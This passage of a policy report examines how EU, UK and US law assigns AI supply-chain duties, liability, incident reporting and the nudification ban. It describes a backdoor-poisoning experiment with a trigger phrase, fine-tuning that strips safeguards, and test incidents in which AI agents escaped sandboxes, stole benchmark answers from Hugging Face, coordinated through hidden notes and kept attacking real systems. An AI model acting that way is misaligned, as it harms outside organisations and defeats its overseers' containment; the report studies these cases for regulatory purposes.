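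The chatbot company would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help the employer. Under the July amendment, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the chatbot company does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to a company that never wanted such customers, but it protects applicants only if employers read and obey the terms.

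Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a part of it. Since July, this has included suppliers of AI models. The agreement must specify the information, access and other help that the provider needs to comply. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains why this is difficult with agents. The recruitment firm may not know which models the vendor uses. If the agent searches the web, the search company may not know that its results affect a hiring decision, because the agent connects to its service only while running.

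Schnurr proposes that each company contract with its direct supplier, which would get what it needs from its own suppliers. Only a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25. This is more practical than asking the recruitment firm to find and contract with every supplier. But Article 25 barely covers contracts further up the chain, so a supplier that hadn't negotiated for information from its own suppliers could be unable to pass it on. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series.

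Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that build on it. This fills part of the gap because the duty applies whether or not the final system is high-risk. The documentation must cover at least the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

The two articles treat open-weight models inconsistently. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from this documentation duty. Article 25 exempts open-source suppliers from its written-agreement requirement, but not if they supply general-purpose models. A recruitment firm that downloads such a model therefore seems to need a written agreement with a developer that may not know the firm exists.

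Article 53 already applies, but the European Parliament and Council's July amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Article 25 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The one-third rule

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could also become the provider of a new model, with its own duties under Article 53. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The company's duties then cover only what it changed.

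For the earlier example of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is 1.2 × 10^25. With 400 billion parameters, the formula for training FLOP gives:

1.2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 400 billion) = 5 trillion tokens

Few companies have that much text to fine-tune on. A run of 300 million tokens, which is large for fine-tuning, would take 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/17,000 of the threshold. On H100 chips that run at 40% of their top speed and cost $3 an hour each, it would cost about $1,500, while reaching the threshold would cost about $25 million.

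A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In this example, a company that didn't know the true figure would face a stricter limit than one that did.

The high threshold spares thousands of small firms from paperwork over minor changes. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how a change affects a model's safety. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments showed that a short fine-tuning run can undo safeguards added after pretraining. Someone could remove a powerful open-weight model's refusals and publish the result without becoming its provider under the guidelines. The test also doesn't cover changes that involve no training, such as new system prompts or a connection to a company's payment software.

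Anyone who turns the altered model into a hiring tool or an undressing tool still has to follow the rules for those systems. The gap concerns the altered model itself, which others can build on without any record of what changed. A requirement to state briefly that a model has been modified, and whether its safeguards still work, would be a small burden and wouldn't depend on FLOP counts.

### Ingredients, records and signatures

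A builder that can't trace its supply chain very far can still ask for records of what it receives. Software companies already use a "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies with a list can check whether they are affected. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require such lists for most software and connected devices from December 2027. The two main list formats now have fields for AI models and datasets, so a list could show which version of a model the hiring tool contains and which CVs it was fine-tuned on. But the law only requires the list to cover top-level components, so it may include little that the builder doesn't already know.

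Dataset records describe where training data came from and what the developer did to it. The AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It also covers companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, but sets no numerical threshold like the Commission's one third.

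Digital signatures make it possible to detect tampering after release. The publisher runs each model file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the fingerprints and check the signature with the publisher's public key. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but a model that was faulty when the publisher signed it will also pass.

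An experiment from October 2025 shows why the origin of training data matters. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted harmful documents in their data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

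The planted text made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, so a random sample like the one in China's standard would almost certainly miss it. The researchers tested a fairly harmless behaviour and don't know whether the result holds for much larger models or for subtler sabotage.

Records wouldn't have revealed the planted documents either. They become useful later, when somebody discovers that a source was poisoned and companies need to know which models were trained on it. They work best for datasets that a company bought or assembled itself, because a record that some text came from the open web doesn't identify who wrote it or why.

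### When a rule makes products less safe

Legislators could put safety duties on the developer, the company that builds on its model, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to compare these options. In the simplest version of their model, a developer makes a product somewhat safe, a downstream firm makes it safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. With the paper's simplest numbers and an even split of revenue:

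developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

downstream firm's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the firm adds)²

| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
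| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the product's final safety level is 0.50. A rule requiring the downstream firm to reach 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, because the developer knows the firm must reach that level anyway and stops spending on safety. The firm then does all the safety work for almost no profit. Rules for both companies double the final safety level and raise both companies' profits, because neither can leave the work to the other.

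Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever the two firms share revenue and have costs of this form, some weak rule on the downstream firm will backfire in this way. A rule that requires at least as much safety as the companies would have reached by themselves can't backfire. The model assumes that everyone can measure safety, that customers pay for it and that the regulator catches every breach. None of these assumptions holds for real AI products, so the result is better treated as a warning about weak rules that apply only downstream than as a forecast.

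Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied rules on competition and subsidies. In their model, one developer sells fine-tuning and use of its model to two competing firms, which might both make legal assistants. The developer sets its prices, the firms choose how much data to fine-tune on, and then they set their own prices. Each unit of data raises a product's quality by one unit, while the costs of preparing the data and running the fine-tuning rise with the square of the amount. Demand for the first firm's product is:

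d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

Here p is price and q is quality. θₚ measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper rival, and θ_q measures how readily they switch to a better one. A ban on hidden fees would raise θₚ, and a ban on exaggerated claims about AI products would raise θ_q.

In this economic model, stronger competition on quality always leaves customers better off, though it reduces the downstream firms' profits. Stronger price competition can leave customers worse off because firms that have to cut prices earn less from each improvement, so they fine-tune less and quality falls. The developer partly offsets this by charging less for fine-tuning. Customers still gain overall when data and computing are expensive, but when these are cheap, the loss of quality outweighs the lower prices.

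By contrast, public subsidies for the developer's computing benefit customers by more than they cost only when data and computing are fairly cheap and the subsidy isn't too large. As chips get cheaper, a government might therefore do better to switch from price rules to subsidies, while quality rules remain useful throughout.

These results concern what customers gain, not safety. A job applicant isn't the hiring tool's customer, so harm to her doesn't count in the model. Qian and colleagues also assume a single developer, which rules out competition between developers.

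### Control, foresight or profit

A common view is that duties should go to whoever controls the relevant part of the system. Cobbe and colleagues lean this way, and criticised the draft AI Act for making downstream companies answer for training they couldn't influence. The final Act partly addresses that criticism by placing duties on model developers. Control is a good basis for a duty to do something specific, such as testing a model or cleaning a dataset, because the company in control can carry it out.

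Others emphasise foresight, since it seems unfair to blame a company for a harm it couldn't have predicted. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that the responsible company needs both knowledge and control. The accountability horizon often leaves these with different companies. The recruitment firm can foresee discrimination but can't retrain the model, while the developer can retrain it but may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. A foresight test also lets companies avoid responsibility by staying ignorant, unless the law requires them to investigate. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such businesses, funded their research.

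A third view is that whoever profits should be liable. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that because blame is hard to assign among many contributors, some have already argued for strict liability, where a company pays for harm without proof of fault, and for enterprise liability, where several related businesses are held liable as if they were one. Victims then don't need to identify which company was at fault, and the richest companies have a reason to look for risks beyond their own part of the supply chain. But a developer might have to pay for misuse it couldn't prevent, and one that gives its weights away may have no profits from the model for victims to claim.

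The duty to prevent harm should probably fall on the company with the most control, because prevention requires someone who can fix the fault. Profit is probably a better basis than control for deciding who owes compensation, since an injured person mainly needs someone who can pay.

### Who pays the victim?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes close to that division. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component is also liable, as is a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they then settle the shares among themselves. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

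The directive also helps victims who cannot get the evidence they need. A court can order a company to disclose documents, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

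The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination, so the rejected applicant would have to rely on equality law and prove her case without these presumptions. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute for AI. Reed and colleagues report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, consulted in January 2026 on a draft statement of how existing private law applies to harm from AI. In their account, whether a business is liable when a machine it uses fails depends on which risks it could foresee and what precautions it took.

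In the United States, liability mostly depends on state law, and courts have begun to apply it to companies along the AI supply chain. A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. The judge allowed that claim because she alleged that Google had helped integrate its technology into the chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had ruled on whether Google was responsible.

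## What duties apply in testing, release, updates and withdrawal?

Lifecycle rules are meant to catch problems before a product hurts people, whereas liability law compensates them afterwards. A company has to test its model before release, monitor it in use, report accidents, check it again after a major change and sometimes withdraw it. These duties are strongest around release and much weaker for models that a company tests or uses privately, although the best-known AI accidents of 2026 happened during private tests.

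### Before release

The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the most detailed steps. During development, signatories run quick tests at points they choose in advance, such as each time training has used a set amount of computing. Before release, they make a full assessment, in which they list the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

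Suppose tests show that a new model can break into a small company's network without human help. The developer might add a classifier that blocks requests for such attacks, then test whether people can get past it. The developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The AI Office doesn't have to approve this report, so the developer decides whether to release the model.

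California's SB 53 lets each company choose its tests in its safety framework, and the RAISE Act will do the same. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model before deploying it. The full set of duties applies to large frontier developers, and few companies qualify. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer.

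Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that laws of this kind give companies an incentive to test less. If a company only has to report what its risk assessments find, and the law doesn't say how thorough those assessments must be, it can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer tests.

### Release in stages

A company can also give a few users access first and the public later. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a small group of partners. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. No law required Anthropic to limit access. In June it released Fable 5 to the public, with the filters described earlier.

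Limiting access to a short list of users is hard to enforce. Within days of the April release, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of the company's vendors, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). But because Anthropic still ran the model, it could cut off an intruder, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

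If a company promises staged release in its framework, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise. A law that required all developers to stage their releases would have to decide who gets access first. Early access is commercially valuable, so developers could favour their own customers if the choice were left to them.

### Monitoring and incident reports

A provider can find problems that its tests missed once people are using its system. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might ask employers every month how many men and women the tool shortlisted. If the share of women fell after an update, the provider would have to find out why.

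Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early-warning system for harmful patterns. Ten similar reports from different countries could point to a product fault that one employer's complaint might not reveal.

The high-risk duties haven't started yet. The July amendment postponed them, like the duties in Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

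Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU code sets fixed deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Companies then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California sets its deadlines in the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, and New York shortened the main deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

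| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
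| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The contents of the reports differ more than the deadlines. California asks for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. Reports under the EU code also cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the company's response. California's reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state will publish an anonymised summary every year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

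### When does an update count as a new product?

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers would put off useful fixes if every update required a new assessment, but without any reassessment a provider could pass with one system and then turn it into another.

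Retraining the hiring tool every month on new CVs would not be a substantial modification if the provider had planned and assessed it at the start. Using the tool to choose which employees to dismiss would be one, because that is a new purpose. Replacing the language model inside the tool is a harder case, which depends on whether the provider had planned for it and whether the new model affects properties the law regulates, such as accuracy or bias.

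The United States has a similar system for medical devices. A manufacturer can give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

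For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner, on condition that it still detects at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Under that plan, the maker could release an update that detected 92% of them but not one that detected 88%.

The FDA examines the plan before the company can use it. In the EU, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including hiring tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A provider could therefore write and approve a plan so broad that few later changes would count as substantial. Outside approval would be an improvement, though it works best for products with one measurable job. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no single test score shows whether an update has made it more dangerous.

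For these models, duties under the EU code depend more on risk than on the size of the change. Companies must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a model's abilities change materially or its safeguards become much less effective. A newly discovered jailbreak could therefore trigger a review even if nobody has altered the model. SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase.

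Whether the EU's high-risk rules apply to older systems also depends on what counts as a "substantial" modification. According to Orrick, a system on the market by 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer's hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Its provider would have reason to describe every later change as minor, or to avoid a major improvement that would bring the tool under the rules.

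### Recall and retirement

Under the AI Act, withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall means getting it back from existing ones or disabling it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU.

A company that runs a closed model can do all of this by switching off access. It can also switch off access for its own reasons, such as an old model costing too much to run. Either way, products built on the model may stop working, so customers need notice unless the danger is urgent.

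A developer cannot recall open weights, because it cannot switch off other people's copies and usually doesn't know who has them. In August 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users already had the files and re-uploaded them there.

A regulator can order a host to remove an open-weight model after release. This makes the model harder for new users to find but doesn't affect existing copies, so testing before release matters far more than any power to act afterwards.

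### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the usual filters to measure the models' full abilities and was running the agents in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers, according to OpenAI (2026). Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

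OpenAI's technical report shows there had been warning signs for weeks. In May agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The agents found another way out the next day.

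They compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack a day later and told the public on 21 July.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without having to break out of the test environment.

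In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data, identified the system as real and continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site for Python programmers, and 15 real systems ran it. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped by itself after identifying its target as real.

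Two more disclosures followed in September. OpenAI confirmed that in May its agents had also got into RubyGems, a code-sharing site. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Soares reports that a Google model accessed the systems of three companies during a security test.

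All these accidents happened during training or testing, not while customers were using a product. The harm was break-ins, stolen credentials and repair work, and none of it depended on the public seeing harmful text or pictures. The malicious code was the nearest thing to content. The Python site's own security system removed Claude's package, but only after about an hour.

Output filters, which were off during these tests, might have helped. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. But a company can't measure a model's full hacking ability with those safeguards running, so the test environment has to contain the model. A rule aimed at these accidents would cover how companies seal off their tests, who monitors the tests and when someone has to stop them.

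Shorter reporting deadlines would have changed little. OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. If the reporting rules applied, its deadline would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. It went public well before all three. But the deadlines run from discovery, which came nine days after the compromise began. Anthropic didn't find its earliest incident, which dates from April, until 24 July.

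### Did anyone have to report them?

Arnold and Llerena argue that state laws in California, New York and Illinois probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the test wasn't designed to provoke that behaviour and the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

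It is hard to know whether an incident meets those conditions before investigating it. Arnold and Llerena would make stolen weights or loss of control reportable even if nobody gets hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would leave the same gap. Its reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

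In the EU, the dispute is about the research exemption. The AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers say this exempts the companies' tests. OpenAI's prototype was never going to reach the market, and Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market.

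The European Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This can be consistent with the exemption for a model intended for customers, because the provider has to show at release that it has dealt with the risks. A prototype that stays in the laboratory is never released, so its provider never has to show this.

One way round the exemption is that it doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did break into real companies, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory or a simulation. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, because OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their tests sealed off.

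The other route is through models already on sale, since the exemption covers only work done before release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by July, OpenAI could hardly claim the exemption for that model's part in the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable.

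The Commission has since asked both companies for more information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies that signed the code may have to review their safety frameworks after an accident with an unreleased model, because the code counts serious incidents and near misses involving "similar models". But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, and the Act's plain wording favours the companies when a prototype never goes on sale. Legislators could keep the exemption for work that stays in the laboratory and end it once a test affects someone else's systems.

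Even then, the power to recall a model would help little, since OpenAI had already deactivated its prototype. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could instead restrict internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

### Lessons from aircraft and medical devices

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

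Since 1976 the US space agency, NASA, has collected more than two million confidential reports of such near misses. Pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. Flying has become much safer in that time, but better aircraft, navigation and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

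Medical devices show how a reporting duty can fail. American manufacturers and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. From the 1990s, surgeons used power morcellators to cut up growths in the womb and remove them through a small incision. The tool could also spread undetected cancer. Although people had seen these cancers return, the FDA received no reports linking them to the device until December 2013, after a patient who was herself a doctor spoke out.

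AI incidents have something in common with both. Anthropic started its review and stopped all its hacking tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. This is the best evidence so far that one AI company's report can help another find its own accidents. But if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in California instead of making a public announcement, Anthropic might have learned nothing before the state's first anonymised summary in 2027.

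As with the morcellator, the people affected may not know that anything happened. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The lack of complaints from them could easily have been mistaken for a good safety record. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor both tests and products.

Some lessons will also become outdated sooner than in aviation, because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades while AI companies replace their models within months. Reports about how a test environment failed are likely to stay useful longer than reports about the quirks of one model.

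Aviation also has independent investigators who can legally take the flight recorders. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack under an agreement with OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena want public authorities to have investigative powers of their own, because a short first report may omit the most important facts, such as how strong the sandbox was and how long the company took to notice the escape.

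## Can the law ban a tool instead of the content it makes?

A product ban forbids a company from selling a risky product, while duties to test and report let the company sell it as long as it takes care. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A regulator can therefore act against an app whose purpose is to undress people in images, without waiting for someone to find a victim.

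Most laws on sexual deepfakes target people rather than tools. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that a range of countries punish distribution, and a smaller but growing number also punish creation. In South Korea, the maximum prison sentence is seven years for making such an image and three for possessing or viewing one. Under these laws, each offender must be prosecuted separately, whereas closing one popular app could stop thousands of offenders at once, at least until they find another.

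### From Grok to a ban

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. End Violence Against Women's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* gives campaigners' estimate of 3 million sexualised images. In January, Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. Both laws regulate X as a platform, and neither banned the supply of undressing tools.

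The UK passed a law in 2025 making it a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force straight away. The Grok controversy prompted it to do so in February 2026, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). On 23 February ministers proposed a further offence for those who make or supply the tools (Home Office and Ministry of Justice memorandum, 2026).

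EU legislators were already working on the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not ban undressing tools, but Parliament and the member states added a ban. Parliament approved the final text in June, as announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment took effect in late July, which gave companies about four months to prepare for the ban.

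### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The prohibition does not apply if the person gives "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(bb) applies the same prohibition to systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as EU criminal law defines it, with no exception for consent.

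The European Union explains the limits of the ban in the law's recitals, the notes that precede its articles. "Realistic" refers to the person and not the setting, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a real woman on the moon but not a cartoon of her. A virtual fitting room is allowed if it keeps intimate parts covered. The ban doesn't cover changing the background of an existing intimate picture, but it does cover making the picture more revealing.

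The ban also doesn't cover partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts. The AI Act would therefore probably allow a system to make many of the Grok pictures, which put women in bikinis, even though they helped to bring the ban about.

The ban on use applies only to deployers, a term that excludes private users. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph doesn't breach the AI Act, so only national criminal law can deal with him.

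National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, as Jarovsky points out. A two-person undressing app that earns €400,000 a year can therefore be fined at most €28,000, while a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €700 million. The power to take the system off the market probably matters more than the fine in the small app's case.

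### An undressing app

The ban covers any system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden images. Under the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5* page, the intended purpose includes what the provider writes in instructions and promotional material. An app advertised as a way to "see anyone naked" is therefore an easy case, because the advertisement alone may be enough to bring it under the ban.

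Such an app could become lawful only by limiting itself to images of people who consent. Recital 12 requires it to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that the user ticks would hardly be enough, since the user has a reason to lie. An adult performer who wants pictures of herself might have to show identification and take a live photograph for comparison.

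The provider could instead rename the product a "swimwear studio" and drop the slogan. The test for systems with other purposes would then apply.

### A chatbot with weak filters

The ban covers a general tool only if its safeguards are inadequate and forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of using it without "significant technical modification". Adequate safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

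After Grok, no company can easily argue that it didn't foresee such requests. Testing can show whether the outcome is reproducible. Suppose an inspector asks a chatbot 500 times to undress photographs of consenting volunteers, and it does so 150 times. With a 30% success rate, the chatbot would probably fall under the ban. The company then installs a better filter, and only 2 of the next 500 requests succeed.

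The second result is harder to judge. If users make 100,000 such requests a day, the filter cuts the images produced from about 30,000 a day to 400. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while recital 12 accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood if they also match the state of the art. The article is binding, and the recital only helps to interpret it. A company could defend the 400 images under the recital, but a court that read the article strictly might disagree.

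Under Recital 12, a company that runs its own chatbot is expected to do more than one that has given its system away, and its safeguards could include following up cases of misuse. Its business customers face less legal risk. For example, a marketing agency can keep using a badly protected chatbot for ordinary advertisements, and it doesn't breach the ban if the chatbot accidentally produces a nude.

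For general-purpose tools, the ban works largely as a legal requirement to moderate content. The company complies by blocking prompts and pictures, and a regulator judges it by how well the blocking works. A filter can't tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, so the company will probably block every realistic nude of a real person, including those that adults want of themselves.

The European Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines on how the bans apply. The draft supplements its earlier guidance on the Act's other prohibitions. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, that earlier guidance isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. Until the new guidelines are final, recital 12 is the main official explanation of "adequate", and it sets no maximum failure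 rate.

### An open-weight image model

The ban applies to AI "systems", and a set of weights without software for using it is arguably only a model. But developers can't rely on this distinction to avoid the ban, because image models often come with that software and recital 12 mentions open-source releases.

Much then depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Deleting a separate safety filter from code that anyone can edit hardly seems significant. Fine-tuning might count because it changes how the model behaves, or might not because a home user can do it in minutes, or download someone else's add-on even faster. A cautious developer would therefore try to make the weights themselves bad at generating nude images, mainly by removing nude pictures from the training data.

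The law is more lenient about what happens after release. When people bypass the safeguards, the developer only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. It can't recall copies it has already released, but it might have to publish a warning and fix the next version.

On a literal reading, the ban also doesn't cover older models. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and Stable Diffusion has been public since 2022. But someone who turns Stable Diffusion into an undressing tool today and publishes the result is probably placing a new system on the market, so the ban would apply to them.

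### Two British offences

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images, such as an undressing tool. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier was offering it for that use, so the supplier's actual intention is not decisive. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent.

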